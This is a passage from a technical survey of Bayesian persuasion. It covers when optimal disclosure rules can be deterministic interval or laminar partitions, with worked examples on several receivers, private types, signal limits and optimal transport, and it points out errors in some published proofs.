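where M_k is the mean state in cell k. These are the tangent planes of the quadratic payoff ½M·DM, so the borders are flat and the cells are convex if Ω is. If D has no positive eigenvalue, the sender does best by revealing nothing.

Like the later proof by Malamud and Schrimpf, this proof relies on the mistaken claim that the set of partitions is compact. The result still holds if D has a positive eigenvalue, because the sender then wants K different means in the limit, so the planes differ and the flat borders between them determine the cells.

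If the sender wants the action to be ω² and the receiver chooses the posterior mean, the formula gives D = 8ω − 2, which is positive above 1/4 and negative below it. Suppose the prior is uniform on the states within 0.01 of some value. If that value is 0.5, a sender with K signals should divide the range into nearly equal intervals. If it is 0.1, the sender should reveal nothing.

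## Several receivers and receivers with private information

A sender often faces several receivers. For example, every investor hears a central bank's announcement, and each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. In the model of Malamud and colleagues, N receivers share a prior, see the same signal k and then play a game in which each receiver's payoff can depend on the others' actions as well as on the state.

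### One public signal

Let G_n be the derivative of receiver n's payoff with respect to its own action. Each receiver's payoff is strictly concave in its own action, so receiver n's action is a best reply exactly when E[G_n(a(k),ω) | k] = 0, where a(k) now lists all N actions. Stacking the N functions into one vector G gives E[G(a(k),ω) | k] = 0, which is the response condition for a single receiver who chooses a vector.

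Concavity guarantees a single solution with one receiver, but not with several. Suppose two firms have G_1 = G_2 = ω − a_1 − a_2. Each firm's payoff is strictly concave in its own quantity, but any pair of quantities that adds up to the posterior mean is an equilibrium.

Malamud and colleagues rule this out by requiring G to be uniformly monotone. For some ε > 0, any two action profiles a and b must satisfy

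(a − b)·(G(a,ω) − G(b,ω)) ≤ −ε|a − b|² in every state,

with a similar limit on how fast G can change. If a and b were both equilibria after signal k, the left-hand side would average to zero, so a and b would have to be the same.

The textbook model of two firms that choose quantities passes the test. If the price is ω − a_1 − a_2 and production is free, then G_1 = ω − 2a_1 − a_2 and G_2 = ω − a_1 − 2a_2. With d = a − b, the left-hand side is −(d_1² + d_2² + (d_1 + d_2)²), which is at most −|d|². After a signal with posterior mean m, each firm produces m/3.

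Purification then works as it does for one receiver, except that there are more functions to preserve. With two firms and five signals, there are 16 instead of 11. Because the equilibrium is unique, the receivers respond to the partition's signals as they did to the original ones.

The argument from analytic functions carries over too. Uniform monotonicity makes the equilibrium change smoothly when the sender shifts a little probability between signals, and the full value of a signal becomes W minus a combination of the G_n, with one multiplier per receiver. If payoffs are real analytic and in generic position, every optimal rule is a partition. As before, this requires a connected state space and merging signals that lead to the same actions. The generic position condition is harder to satisfy with more receivers, because each one adds two coefficients that could produce a tie.

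In the example with two firms, every optimal rule can be a partition even though the condition fails. Suppose the sender maximises total surplus, ωQ − Q²/2, where Q is total output. Surplus is linear in ω, as are G_1 and G_2, so the payoffs are not in generic position. But the expected surplus after a signal with posterior mean m is 4m²/9, which is strictly convex. Every optimal rule is therefore a partition into intervals, once the sender merges signals with the same mean. If ω is uniform, the intervals have equal length.

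### When the game has several equilibria

Malamud and colleagues note that without strict monotonicity there could be several equilibria. The sender's payoff then depends on which equilibrium the receivers play, as well as on the rule.

Suppose ω is uniform on [0,1] and two investors each decide whether to invest. An investor gets ω − 3/4 from investing alone and 1/2 more if the other also invests. If the posterior mean is between 1/4 and 3/4, there is an equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does. A sender who wants investment and can count on the better equilibrium should reveal nothing, and both will always invest. A sender who expects the worse equilibrium must push the posterior mean strictly above 3/4. It can announce whether ω is above a cutoff slightly higher than 1/2, which makes the probability of investment arbitrarily close to 1/2 but never equal to it.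 This sender has no optimal rule, so we cannot ask whether the optimal rule is a partition.

Purification still works if the game has finitely many actions. The sender can add every receiver's payoff from every combination of actions to the list. The partition then gives the receivers the same expected payoff table after each signal as the original policy, so the equilibria are the same. With a continuum of actions, the list can cover only finitely many of them, so the partition preserves the equilibrium the sender intended but might add others.

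Less of the analytic argument extends to several receivers. For the firms with G_1 = G_2, a small change in the posterior determines the change in total output but not how the firms split that change. The matrix of derivatives of G has no inverse, so the multipliers are undefined.

### Private signals

The sender may also be able to send each receiver a separate signal. A rule then assigns a profile of signals to each state, and each receiver sees only their own signal. With two receivers and two possible signals each, there are four profiles.

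For purification, we can treat each profile of signals as one signal. If the receivers have finitely many actions, the list of functions whose averages must be preserved contains the constant 1 and every receiver's payoff from every combination of actions. The theorem of Dvoretzky and his co-authors then gives a map from states to profiles that preserves all these averages. A receiver's expected payoff after its own signal can be computed from them, so the game has the same equilibria.

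A slightly changed version of a game from Zeng shows how correlated private signals can become a partition. Each receiver chooses L or R. Their payoffs are the numbers below multiplied by ω, which is uniform on [0,1]. In this version neither receiver knows ω, and the sender wants to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

| | Receiver 2 plays L | Receiver 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver 1 plays L | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
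| Receiver 1 plays R | 8, 1 | 0, 0 |

The sender likes (L, L) best, but a receiver who is sure that the other will play L prefers R. After a public signal, the best equilibrium is (L, R) or (R, L), which is worth 9ω, or 4.5 on average.

The sender can do better with private signals. Suppose the sender recommends (L, L) with probability 0.2, (L, R) with probability 0.4 and (R, L) with probability 0.4. A receiver who hears L thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the other also heard L. Playing L is then worth 6/3 + 2/3 = 8/3 times the average state, the same as playing R, so the receiver is willing to follow. A receiver who hears R knows that the other heard L, and gets 8 instead of 6 by following. The sum is now 9.6ω, or 4.8 on average. This is the maximum, because receivers who hear L will follow only if (L, R) and (R, L) are each at least twice as likely as (L, L).

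The sender can do the same with a partition:

- (L, L) if ω is between 0.4 and 0.6,
- (L, R) if ω is between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8,
- (R, L) in the remaining states.

These cells have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and each has a mean of 1/2, so the receivers face the same choices as under the lottery. Receiver 1 hears L whenever ω is between 0.2 and 0.8 and can't tell whether it is in the middle of that range. Three intervals with cuts at about 0.447 and 0.775 would also work. They change the probabilities of the profiles, but the receivers' payoffs depend only on each cell's probability times its mean, and these products are still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2.

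In Zeng's original version, both receivers know ω, and the lottery has no deterministic equivalent. Under a deterministic rule, each receiver can work out from ω what the other has heard, so in every state they play an ordinary equilibrium of the table, worth at most 9ω. The atomless prior does not help, because a receiver who knows ω puts probability 1 on a single state and so has no uncertainty about the state that the rule could use to hide the other's signal.

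In a game with a continuum of agents, *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* (2024) finds a simple optimal private rule that reveals the state to a fixed share of the agents and nothing to the rest. Depending on the payoffs, this share can be zero, one or something in between.

### Receivers who report their types

Receivers may also have private information, such as a buyer's taste or a firm's costs, which economists call the receiver's type. In Zeng's model, the sender commits to a mechanism that selects a disclosure rule based on the types receivers report. Each receiver then sees a private message and acts. Receivers can lie about their types and ignore any recommendation.

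Zeng proves that every such mechanism has a deterministic equivalent, in which the reports and the state together determine every message. The two mechanisms have the same equilibria, and in each of these the sender and every type of every receiver get the same payoff. The theorem has three conditions:

- The prior over states is atomless, and the state is independent of the types. The types may be correlated with each other.
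- There are finitely many actions and messages.
- Each player's payoff is a finite sum of terms f(ω,a)g(t,a), where t lists the types. Zeng calls such payoffs pseudo-separable. For example, a buyer who gets ω − t from a purchase meets this condition, and so does any payoff that is a polynomial in ω, t and a.

With finitely many types, separability is unnecessary, because the sender can apply the Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem once for each combination of reports. With infinitely many types, each type can have its own payoff function, so there may be infinitely many averages to preserve, and the theorem covers only finitely many. Separability solves this problem, because every type's payoff then combines the same finitely many functions of the state.

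The other problem is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable partition exists for each report. If we choose one arbitrarily for each of uncountably many reports, the resulting mechanism may not be measurable, and the probability of a message would then be undefined. Zeng solves this by adapting a 2003 theorem by Jean-François Mertens. The adapted theorem assigns a partition to every achievable list of averages, and this assignment varies measurably with the list. For each report, the new mechanism uses the partition assigned to the averages that the randomised rule would produce.

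With a uniform state and a buyer who gets ω − t, we can write the choice explicitly. Suppose the original rule recommends buying in state ω with probability π(ω,t) after report t. Only two averages matter, the overall probability q of the recommendation and the average p of ωπ(ω,t). The sender can instead recommend buying exactly when ω is in the interval of width q centred at p/q. This interval fits inside [0,1], and it varies measurably with t because p and q do.

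Zeng uses this to solve a problem in which the sender earns ω from each purchase and the buyer's type t has density 20t³(1 − t). The optimal mechanism earns the sender 0.2644, compared with 0.2619 under full disclosure and 0.0938 under no disclosure. The sender recommends buying to types up to 0.745 whenever ω is at least t, to types between 0.745 and 0.873 whenever ω is at least 0.745, and never to higher types. The sender could get the same result without asking the buyer to report a type, by revealing ω when it is below 0.745 and otherwise saying only that it is higher. The mean of the pooled states is 0.873, which is just high enough for type 0.873 to buy.

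The mutual purification method that Chen and colleagues developed for auctions and other collective choices does not prove this result. It requires each agent's payoff to separate the agent's own type from everyone else's, which Zeng does not assume. The settings also differ, because an auction assigns the object itself and a persuasion mechanism can only send messages.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

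The prosecutor's problem shows why the prior must be atomless. Zeng also gives examples for the other conditions.

Suppose the receiver's type t and the state ω are independent and uniform on [0,1], and the receiver earns 1 for guessing correctly whether ω is at least t. The sender reports which half of [0,1] contains ω, and the report is right 80% of the time. Types between 0.5 and 0.6875 do best by following the report, which gives them an expected payoff of 1.1 − 0.6t. No partition can give all of these types that payoff. A partition always sends the same signal in a given state, so as t rises past that state, the receiver's guess there goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The expected payoff therefore changes with t at a rate of −1 or +1, not −0.6.

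The payoff here is not separable, because each type t cares about a different function of the state, one that jumps at t. But the loss from using a partition can be tiny. Suppose the sender divides [0,1] into hundredths and, within each, reports the correct half in the first four fifths of the states and the wrong half in the rest. If t is a multiple of 0.01, a receiver who follows the report earns exactly the original payoff. Any other type who follows it earns within 0.0032 of the original payoff.

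The state and the types must also be close to independent. In another of Zeng's examples, the receiver gets ω − t from acting, which is separable, but pairs with ω above t are twice as likely as pairs with ω below t. Each type therefore gives double weight to states above its own t, so the types again have different functions, this time with a kink at t. By a similar argument, no partition can match the noisy report.

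Zeng's example with a continuum of messages, mentioned earlier, does not work as printed. Its randomised rule spreads messages uniformly over [0,1], and payoffs depend only on how one receiver responds to the message. A deterministic rule can produce the same distribution of messages if the sender sends F(ω), where F is the state's cumulative distribution function. Zeng's proof that no deterministic rule can do this assumes that the boundary of any measurable set of real numbers contains at most countably many points. This is false for the rational numbers, whose boundary is the whole line.

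The restriction to finitely many messages is still needed. Suppose ω is uniform on [0,1], and the sender tosses a coin to decide whether to reveal the state or send a blank message. If payoffs depend on the averages of both ω and ω², a partition that replaces this policy must preserve both averages. After a revealing message, the average of ω² equals the square of the average of ω, which is possible only if the receiver is certain of the state. The partition would therefore have to reveal exactly half of the states in every interval, however short, which is impossible.

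### Menus of laminar partitions

Candogan and Strack (2021), in *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents*, describe the shape of the cells, which Zeng's theorem does not, but for a narrower class of problems. In their setting, the state is a single number with an atomless prior, each receiver has finitely many types, which are independent of the state, and all payoffs are linear in the state. They show that with one receiver, or with several receivers who have finitely many actions, some optimal mechanism uses a laminar partition for each combination of types.

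A partition is laminar if, for any two cells, the smallest intervals containing them are either nested or disjoint. Each cell is then an interval, possibly with smaller intervals cut out, so two endpoints per cell describe the whole partition. The three cells in the game with L and R form a laminar partition, because the second surrounds the first and the third surrounds the second.

Suppose ω is uniform on [0,1] and a randomised rule leads to posterior means of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A partition can produce the same means with the same probabilities. It assigns the interval from 0.15 to 0.45 to the lowest signal, the interval from 0.55 to 0.85 to the highest, and the remaining states to the middle one. Each interval has the right probability and mean, so the remaining states must have probability 0.4 and mean 0.5. Candogan and Strack show by induction that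 this method works for any finite list of means that some rule can produce, whether or not the rule is optimal. It never adds a signal, so a sender limited to K signals can use it too.

When the receiver has no private information, bi-pooling needs at most two means per interval. A menu adds constraints to keep the receiver from misreporting. The rule meant for one type must be at least as good for that type as any other rule on the menu, and no other type may prefer it to its own. This puts as many constraints on each rule as there are types, and each constraint can add one mean. With one receiver, an interval therefore needs at most two more means than there are types.

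A two-type example shows why the sender might want a menu. Suppose the state ω is uniform on [0,1] and the receiver's payoff from action a is −(a − ω)², so the receiver chooses the posterior mean. The receiver is equally likely to be type A or type B. The sender earns 1 if type A chooses 0.1 or 0.6, or if type B chooses 0.3 or 0.7, and 0 otherwise.

- For type A, the sender says whether ω is above 0.2. The means are 0.1 and 0.6.
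- For type B, the sender says "high" if ω is between 0.45 and 0.95 and "low" otherwise. The means are 0.7 and 0.3.

The posterior mean has variance 0.04 under both rules, so both types are indifferent between them and willing to report truthfully. The sender always earns 1. If both types had to see the same signal, they would choose the same action, which would suit at most one of them, and the sender would earn at most 1/2.

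Candogan and Strack prove that if the sender's payoff is never negative, showing everyone the most valuable rule on the menu earns at least the best payoff divided by the number of types. In some problems, no public signal earns more than that fraction. But when the receiver has only two actions, letting him report his type does not help the sender under some common assumptions about payoffs.

In a more realistic example from the paper, a seller controls what a buyer learns about a product's quality and wants to sell as many units as possible. Quality is uniform on [0,1], and the buyer's taste for the product is low, medium or high. When quality is between 0.79 and 0.83, the optimal menu leads the low and high types to buy two units but the medium type only one. The low type buys nothing when quality is at its highest or lowest, because pooling some of the best states with the worst makes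 the low type's information less useful to a high type who might pretend to be low.

With several receivers, each cell recommends an action to every receiver, and the receivers don't learn which cell the state is in. In one example, a mediator advises two firms on whether to produce zero, one or two units, and neither firm knows demand or the other's costs. To maximise profits, the mediator more often has one firm produce two units and the other none, while to maximise consumer surplus it more often has each firm produce one. Candogan and Strack's *Supplement to “Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents”* (2023) includes a two-player game in which every optimal laminar mechanism needs more cells in one interval than the one-receiver bound allows.

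### A receiver who already knows something about the state

The types so far have mostly been independent of the state. A receiver may also already have information about the state, which the sender can add to but not take away. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, asks which distributions of posterior means the sender can then produce.

The distribution of the receiver's final posterior means must satisfy two natural constraints. It must be at least as spread out as the distribution of means the receiver started with, because new information can't undo old information. The distribution of the state must be at least as spread out as the distribution of final means. One distribution is at least as spread out as another if it has the same mean and gives every convex function at least as high an average. For a receiver who starts with only the prior, the second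 constraint alone is enough, as in bi-pooling.

Sorokin proves that, if the state has a positive density, the two constraints are sufficient exactly when the receiver's initial information is an interval partition. That is, before the sender's signal arrives, the receiver knows only which interval contains the state, and some intervals can be single points.

Suppose the state is uniform on [0,1] and the receiver knows which half it is in. The receiver's initial belief is then the prior restricted to that half, with mean 1/4 or 3/4. The two constraints fix the probability and mean of each half, so the sender can solve the problem separately for each half and combine the results.

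Suppose instead that the receiver has seen a noisy signal. It is L if the state is below 0.4, H if it is above 0.6, and decided by a coin toss in between. The receiver's initial mean is 0.26 after L and 0.74 after H. Final means of 1/4 and 3/4 are slightly more spread out than these and less spread out than the state, so they meet both constraints. But a receiver who saw L knows that the state is at most 0.6, so their final mean can't be 3/4. It would always have to be 1/4, which is impossible because it must average 0.26.

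A sender who earns 1 when the final mean is 1/4 or 3/4, and 0 otherwise, would therefore overestimate its payoff if it checked only the two constraints. If the sender can see the receiver's signal, its best policy after L is to separate the states above about 0.57, so that the remaining states have a mean of 1/4. With the mirror-image policy after H, it earns about 0.97 instead of 1.

#### Why only interval partitions work

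Sorokin's proof uses targets that pool one short interval of states at its prior mean and reveal every other state. If the interval is short enough and lies where the receiver is still uncertain, the target meets both constraints. Only pooling exactly those states can produce it. A receiver with noisy information would usually weigh the pooled states differently from the prior and so reach a different mean. If all such targets are possible, then moving the ends of the interval shows that the receiver's initial mean, averaged over the signals that could occur in a given state, is the same throughout each region of uncertainty. Since the initial mean is also the expected state, it can't vary within the region, so the receiver knows only which region contains the state.

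Every impossible target has others near it that also meet both constraints and are impossible. In the noisy example, the target stays impossible if we mix it with any other distribution that meets the constraints, as long as the other has a weight below 3/175, or about 1.7%. The problem can also arise when the receiver rules out no states. In a second example, where the states lie between 0 and 1, a target that squeezes the middle half of the states close to 1/2 conflicts with the initial beliefs of nine receivers in ten.

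If the original prior is atomless and the receiver's initial signal has finitely many possible values, the signal gives the sender no reason to randomise. The receiver's belief after each signal is also atomless, so a sender who sees the signal can purify the rule for each signal separately. If the sender can't see it, the list of functions used in the purification must include a copy of each function for every signal, weighted by the probability of that signal in each state.

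#### An auction

The distribution of final means matters most when other people react to it. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, each bidder bids the object's expected value to them. Telling one bidder more therefore also changes the bids that the others face. Sorokin finds the best disclosure rule for a seller who uses the same rule to tell each bidder about their own valuation, when bidders already know which interval their valuation is in.

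With two bidders, the seller should reveal nothing beyond what they already know. With three bidders who know only the prior, it should reveal valuations in the lowest quarter of the distribution and pool the rest. If the three bidders already know whether they are in the top quarter, the seller should reveal valuations in the lowest three eighths, pool the remaining valuations below the top quarter, and tell bidders in the top quarter nothing new. An optimal rule never needs to randomise.

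## What happens as the number of signals grows

Malamud and colleagues study partitions with K signals mainly as a step towards the problem in which the sender can use any number of signals, even a continuum. They let K grow and ask which properties of the best partitions still hold.

The sender's best payoff never falls when K rises, because the sender can leave a signal unused. Malamud and colleagues prove that, as K grows, this payoff converges to the best payoff with unlimited signals. They start from any rule, sort its posteriors into finitely many groups of similar posteriors, and merge the signals within each group. The receiver's action and the sender's payoff change continuously with the posterior, so the loss from merging vanishes as the groups get smaller.

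The payoff W = a₁a₂ with a uniform prior on the unit square shows how fast this can happen. Wang interprets W as the expected commission of a platform that recommends products. The first coordinate of the state is the product's value to a consumer, and the second is the platform's commission. The consumer buys if the expected value exceeds a private cost uniform on [0,1], so the probability of a sale is a₁ and the expected commission is a₁a₂.

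As before, the best policy with unlimited signals is to reveal the sum ω₁ + ω₂. With K signals, the platform should divide the sum into K intervals. It then earns 1/4 plus a quarter of the variance of the posterior mean of the sum.

| Signals | Cuts in ω₁ + ω₂ | Payoff | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.2500 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2778 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 0.75 and 1.25 | 0.2852 | 84.4% |
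| 4 | 0.618, 1 and 1.382 | 0.2878 | 90.7% |
| Unlimited | reveals the sum | 0.2917 | 100% |

Wang shows that no countable set of posterior means, finite or infinite, achieves the value in the last row, because every optimal rule makes the action depend on the exact sum.

### A limit of partitions can be a lottery

For every finite number of signals K, some optimal rule is a partition. We might therefore expect that, with unlimited signals, some optimal rule is deterministic, meaning it sends a single signal in each state. Malamud and colleagues state this as a theorem, and Malamud and Schrimpf repeat it.

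For each K, they take the best partition and write the receiver's action as a function of the state. They then claim that some subsequence of these functions converges in mean square because the functions are bounded. Boundedness does not guarantee this. The ever finer stripes in their approximation argument are bounded, but no subsequence of them converges in mean square.

The theorem itself is also false. Suppose ω lies between 0 and 6. It is below 2 with probability 1/4, between 2 and 4 with probability 1/2, and above 4 with probability 1/4, and it is uniform within each range. The receiver's action a is the posterior mean, and the sender's payoff is

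W(a,ω) = −((ω − a)² − 1)².

This sender wants the action to differ from the state by exactly 1, and earns 0 if it always succeeds. It can do so by randomising. States below 2 lead to the action ω + 1, and states above 4 lead to ω − 1. For states between 2 and 4, the sender chooses either action with equal probability. If the action is 1.5, for example, the state is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5, so the posterior mean is 1.5.

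No deterministic policy earns 0. A state ω below 2 has to lead to the action ω + 1, because the action ω − 1 would need a matching state below 0. The action 1.5 then needs the states 0.5 and 2.5 in equal proportions, but states near 2.5 are twice as likely as states near 0.5. If 2.5 always leads to the same action as 0.5, their mean is about 1.83 rather than 1.5, and if it never does, the state 0.5 is on its own. The same problem arises for every action between 1 and 3.

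The payoffs are real analytic and in generic position, so for every finite K, every optimal K-signal rule is a partition once the sender merges signals with the same action. By contrast, no optimal rule is deterministic when the number of signals is unlimited. With 20 signals, the sender can cut each range into ten equal pieces, then pool each low piece with the inner half of the matching middle piece and each high piece with the outer half. This loses about 0.013 relative to the optimum with unlimited signals, and the same method with 200 signals loses about 0.00013. As the number of signals grows, the method splits the middle range into finer stripes, which approach a coin toss for each middle state.

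The example also refutes the theorem for moment persuasion. Multiplying out the payoff shows that its expected value depends only on the posterior averages of ω, ω², ω³ and ω⁴, so we can treat those four averages as the action. Bi-pooling does guarantee a deterministic optimum when the payoff depends only on the posterior mean of a single number.

### Transporting states to actions

The conditions that Malamud and colleagues derive for an optimal rule do not depend on the faulty step, because Malamud and colleagues also prove them by directly making small changes to an optimal rule. These conditions connect persuasion to optimal transport, a branch of mathematics.

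In the standard illustration of optimal transport, mines produce ore, factories need it, and a planner must ship it as cheaply as possible. In Monge's version, each mine sends all its ore to one factory. In Leonid Kantorovich's later version, a mine can split its output. For persuasion, the mines are states and the factories are actions. A deterministic policy assigns each state to one action, as in Monge's version, while a sender who randomises can split a state among several actions, as in Kantorovich's.

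Let a*(ω) be the action of a receiver who knows the state, and let x(a) be the multiplier for action a, calculated as for K signals. The cost of moving state ω to action a is

c(a,ω) = W(a*(ω),ω) − W(a,ω) + x(a)G(a,ω).

This is the sender's payoff from revealing ω, minus the full value of using the signal for a in that state. The response condition makes the last term average to zero after every signal. The average loss from a rule is therefore the payoff from full disclosure minus the payoff from the rule, and the sender wants to minimize it.

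With unlimited signals, as with K, an optimal rule sends each state to the action in use with the highest full value, which is now the one with the lowest cost. That cost is never positive, because otherwise the sender would gain by revealing the state. With only K signals, the sender may have to accept positive costs because it has no spare signal for revealing the state.

Malamud and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy solves Monge's problem for its own set of actions. No other assignment of states to those actions can have a lower average cost, because the policy already assigns each state to the action with the lowest cost for that state. In the ordinary transport problem the destinations are given, but here the destinations are the actions, and the sender has to choose them too. Choosing them is the hard part.

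Malamud and Schrimpf add that, with the locations and their probabilities fixed, the sender couldn't raise its payoff even by ignoring the response condition. In fact, ignoring it can't lower the expected cost but can raise the sender's expected payoff, E[W]. Suppose ω is uniform on [0,1], the receiver matches the posterior mean, and W = 2a² − aω. The cost is then (ω − a)², so full disclosure is optimal and earns 1/3. If the sender could ignore the response condition and assign the same actions in reverse order, with a = 1 − ω, it would earn 1/2.

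An optimal rule is deterministic if almost every state has a single lowest-cost action under it. This condition fails in the coin-toss example, where the actions ω − 1 and ω + 1 both cost −1 for every state ω in the middle range. Any two given actions tie in at most a few states, which is why the analyticity argument works for finite K. But with a continuum of actions, every middle state can have its own tied pair.

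### Bregman divergence

In moment persuasion, the multiplier is minus the gradient of W, and the cost becomes

c(a,ω) = W(g(ω)) − W(a) − ∇W(a)·(g(ω) − a).

This cost is the height of W at g(ω) above the plane that touches its graph at a. It is a Bregman divergence, which acts as a kind of distance when W is convex. For W(a) = |a|², it is the squared distance between g(ω) and a. If W isn't convex, the cost can be negative, and the sender then gains from pooling.

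The platform's cost is (ω₁ − a₁)(ω₂ − a₂), which is negative when a product is better than its pool's average in one respect and worse in the other. Revealing only the sum gives the action a₁ = a₂ = (ω₁ + ω₂)/2, so the cost is −(ω₁ − ω₂)²/4. The average cost is −1/24, which matches the increase in payoff from 1/4 under full disclosure to 7/24 when only the sum is revealed.

The price-function test requires that, for every average a posterior could produce, at least one action in use has a cost of zero or less. Malamud and Schrimpf prove that a rule is optimal if it passes this test and sends each state to the lowest-cost action in use.

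### Quadratic payoffs

We can solve the problem with unlimited signals completely if W is quadratic, the receiver's action matches the posterior mean, and the prior is elliptical. Here, an elliptical prior has mean zero and a density that is constant on ellipses of the same shape, as a normal density is.

Rescale the state so that its coordinates z₁, ..., zₙ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and rotate the axes so that W has no cross terms. Then

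W = λ₁m₁² + ... + λₙmₙ²,

where mᵢ is the posterior mean of zᵢ. The average of mᵢ² is zero if the receiver learns nothing about the mean of zᵢ, and equals the variance of zᵢ if the receiver learns zᵢ exactly. So the sender wants to reveal every coordinate with a positive λ and leave the posterior means of those with a negative λ at zero. It can do both, because learning some coordinates of a rescaled elliptical state doesn't change the mean of the others.

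Malamud and Schrimpf credit Wataru Tamura with this solution for normal priors and extend it to all elliptical priors. They also show that no other policy, linear or not, is optimal if every λ is nonzero. Only the posterior means are unique, since the sender could add information that leaves them unchanged.

Suppose W = a₁a₂ and the coordinates are independent and normal, with standard deviations 2 and 1. The sender's best policy is to reveal ω₁/2 + ω₂, which gives an expected payoff of 1. Revealing ω₁ + ω₂ gives only 0.8, and full disclosure gives 0. With K signals, the sender divides the range of ω₁/2 + ω₂ into K intervals and reveals which one contains the sum. Two signals give 64% of the payoff from revealing the sum exactly, three give 81% and four give 88%.

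#### Revealing only the direction

With quadratic payoffs, the receiver learns even extreme values of the revealed coordinates. A sender who dislikes extreme actions may prefer to hide those values. Suppose the state ω is uniform on a disc of radius 1.5 and the sender's payoff is W = |a|² − 0.4|a|⁴. If the sender reveals only the direction of ω from the centre, every action has length 1 and the payoff is 0.6, compared with 0.45 under full disclosure.

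No rule earns more than 0.6. For lengths r ≥ 0, the function r² − 0.4r⁴ is never above its tangent line at r = 1, which is 0.2 + 0.4r. The average length of the actions can't exceed the average length of the states, which is 1, so the average value of the tangent line is at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

Malamud and Schrimpf apply this result to a lobbyist with a payoff of this form, and say that revealing only the direction is optimal whenever the average length of the state is large enough. Their theorem doesn't support this, because it requires the payoff to be rising at that length. If we replace 0.4 with 1, revealing the direction earns 0, the same as revealing nothing. The sender can instead report the opposite direction for states within about 0.79 of the centre. This shortens every action to about 0.71 and earns 0.25, the maximum of W.

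### How many dimensions the sender reveals

In the quadratic case, the number of revealed dimensions is the number of positive λ's. For moment persuasion more generally, Malamud and colleagues prove that, near any action, the set of actions in use has dimension at most the number of non-negative eigenvalues of the Hessian of W (the matrix of its second derivatives). They use Hausdorff dimension, which also covers irregular sets such as fractals.

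The proof compares two nearby actions in use. Between them, W can't rise above the straight line joining its values at the two actions. If it did, the sender could gain by pooling some states from each signal under a new signal. So the Hessian can't be negative along the direction from one action to the other. If the Hessian has ν non-negative eigenvalues, two different nearby actions can't agree in all ν corresponding coordinates, so those coordinates determine the whole action among nearby ones.

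For W = a₁a₂, the Hessian has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so the actions lie on a curve. In the disc example, W curves downwards along each radius and upwards around the circle, and the actions form a circle.

The dimension of the set of actions can depend heavily on how receivers respond. Malamud and Schrimpf consider a seller with N types of customer, each with its own value for the product. The state consists of these N values and the seller's profit per sale, so it has N + 1 dimensions. The set of actions can have up to N dimensions if every type's probability of buying is a convex function of its expected value, but at most one if every type's probability is concave.

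#### Pools with probability zero

When a partition has K signals, at least one cell has probability 1/K or more. In the limit as K goes to infinity, every cell can have probability zero. The platform's cells are bands of the square, which narrow to line segments as K grows.

On such a segment, the consumer knows ω₁ + ω₂ but not how it divides into value and commission. Malamud and Schrimpf show that when the action has M dimensions, the averages g(ω) in the pool for action a lie in a flat set whose dimension is at most M minus the number of positive eigenvalues of the Hessian of W at a. If a pool extended in a direction in which W curves upwards, the sender could gain by splitting it in that direction. The split takes an extra signal, which a sender limited to K signals may not have. When the state is a single number, pools of positive probability remain possible even with unlimited signals,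 but only at actions where W doesn't curve upwards.

### Uncountably many components

Wang's work on convex order describes how finely such a policy can divide the state space. For a given distribution of posterior means, Wang divides the states into convex components, such that every rule producing that distribution pools states only if they lie in the same component or on its boundary. For the platform, the components are the segments on which ω₁ + ω₂ is constant.

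On a line, the components are intervals and single points, and only countably many can be intervals. In the square, there are uncountably many segments. Each segment leads to only one posterior mean, which is within Wang's bound of the component's dimension plus one, but the policy still needs a continuum of signals.

The bound comes from rules that are not averages of two other rules, and at least one optimal rule is of this kind. If the boundaries of the components have probability zero, a rule is of this kind exactly when the means in almost every component are affinely independent. If the boundaries have positive probability, this condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, suppose the state is equally likely to be the midpoint of any of the four sides of a square or to come from a uniform distribution over the whole square. The sender tosses a hidden coin and either sends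 "centre" or reveals which of the five cases occurred, with "centre" as the signal for the uniform case. Every component has one mean, but the rule is the average of always sending "centre" and always revealing the case.

A prior with a density doesn't always solve this problem. In two dimensions, the boundaries have no area if their union is measurable. But in three dimensions, David Larman showed in 1971 that the endpoints of a compact set of disjoint line segments can have positive volume. Wang leaves open whether any disclosure rule can produce such components.

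### When the sender stops using new signals

A limit on signals sometimes doesn't matter because the sender wouldn't use more signals even if they were available. The sender who wants posterior means of 0.4 and 0.6 needs only two. *Screening with Persuasion* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) shows that this is always the case for a seller who controls both the prices and the buyers' information.

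In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, a seller offers a menu of qualities at posted prices. A buyer with value v who gets quality q at price p earns vq − p, but initially knows only the distribution of values. The seller chooses both the menu and what each buyer learns about v. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the optimum has finitely many signals and items, even when values are continuous. It has at most one more signal than items, with the extra signal going to buyers who buy nothing, and at least one optimal rule partitions the values into intervals.

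Information costs the seller money because a buyer who knows that their value is high can choose a cheaper item, so the seller has to leave them some surplus. Suppose the seller tells buyers in a small range of values exactly what their values are. Giving them all the same quality instead would move quality away from its most profitable level, which causes only a second-order loss. Pooling their information as well reduces the surplus that the seller must leave to buyers, which is a first-order gain. If the range is small enough, the gain exceeds the loss, so the seller earns more by pooling these buyers than by telling them their exact values.

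For example, suppose values are uniform on [0,1] and an item of quality q costs q²/2 to produce. If buyers know their values, the best menu has a continuum of items and earns 1/12, or about 0.083. If the seller reveals only whether a value is above 1/3, buyers above the cutoff expect a value of 2/3, and the seller can sell them a single item of quality 2/3 at a price of 4/9. This earns 4/27, or about 0.148. If the seller also reveals whether a value is above 0.9 and adds a second item for those buyers, profit falls to about 0.133, even with the best qualities and prices, because those buyers now need a discount to keep them from choosing the first item.

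Bergemann and colleagues show that one item is optimal if the marginal cost of quality is convex and the distribution of values doesn't have heavy tails. With finitely many, equally spaced values, they show that the seller must pool some of them if the distribution's entropy is above log₂ 9 bits, the entropy of nine equally likely values.

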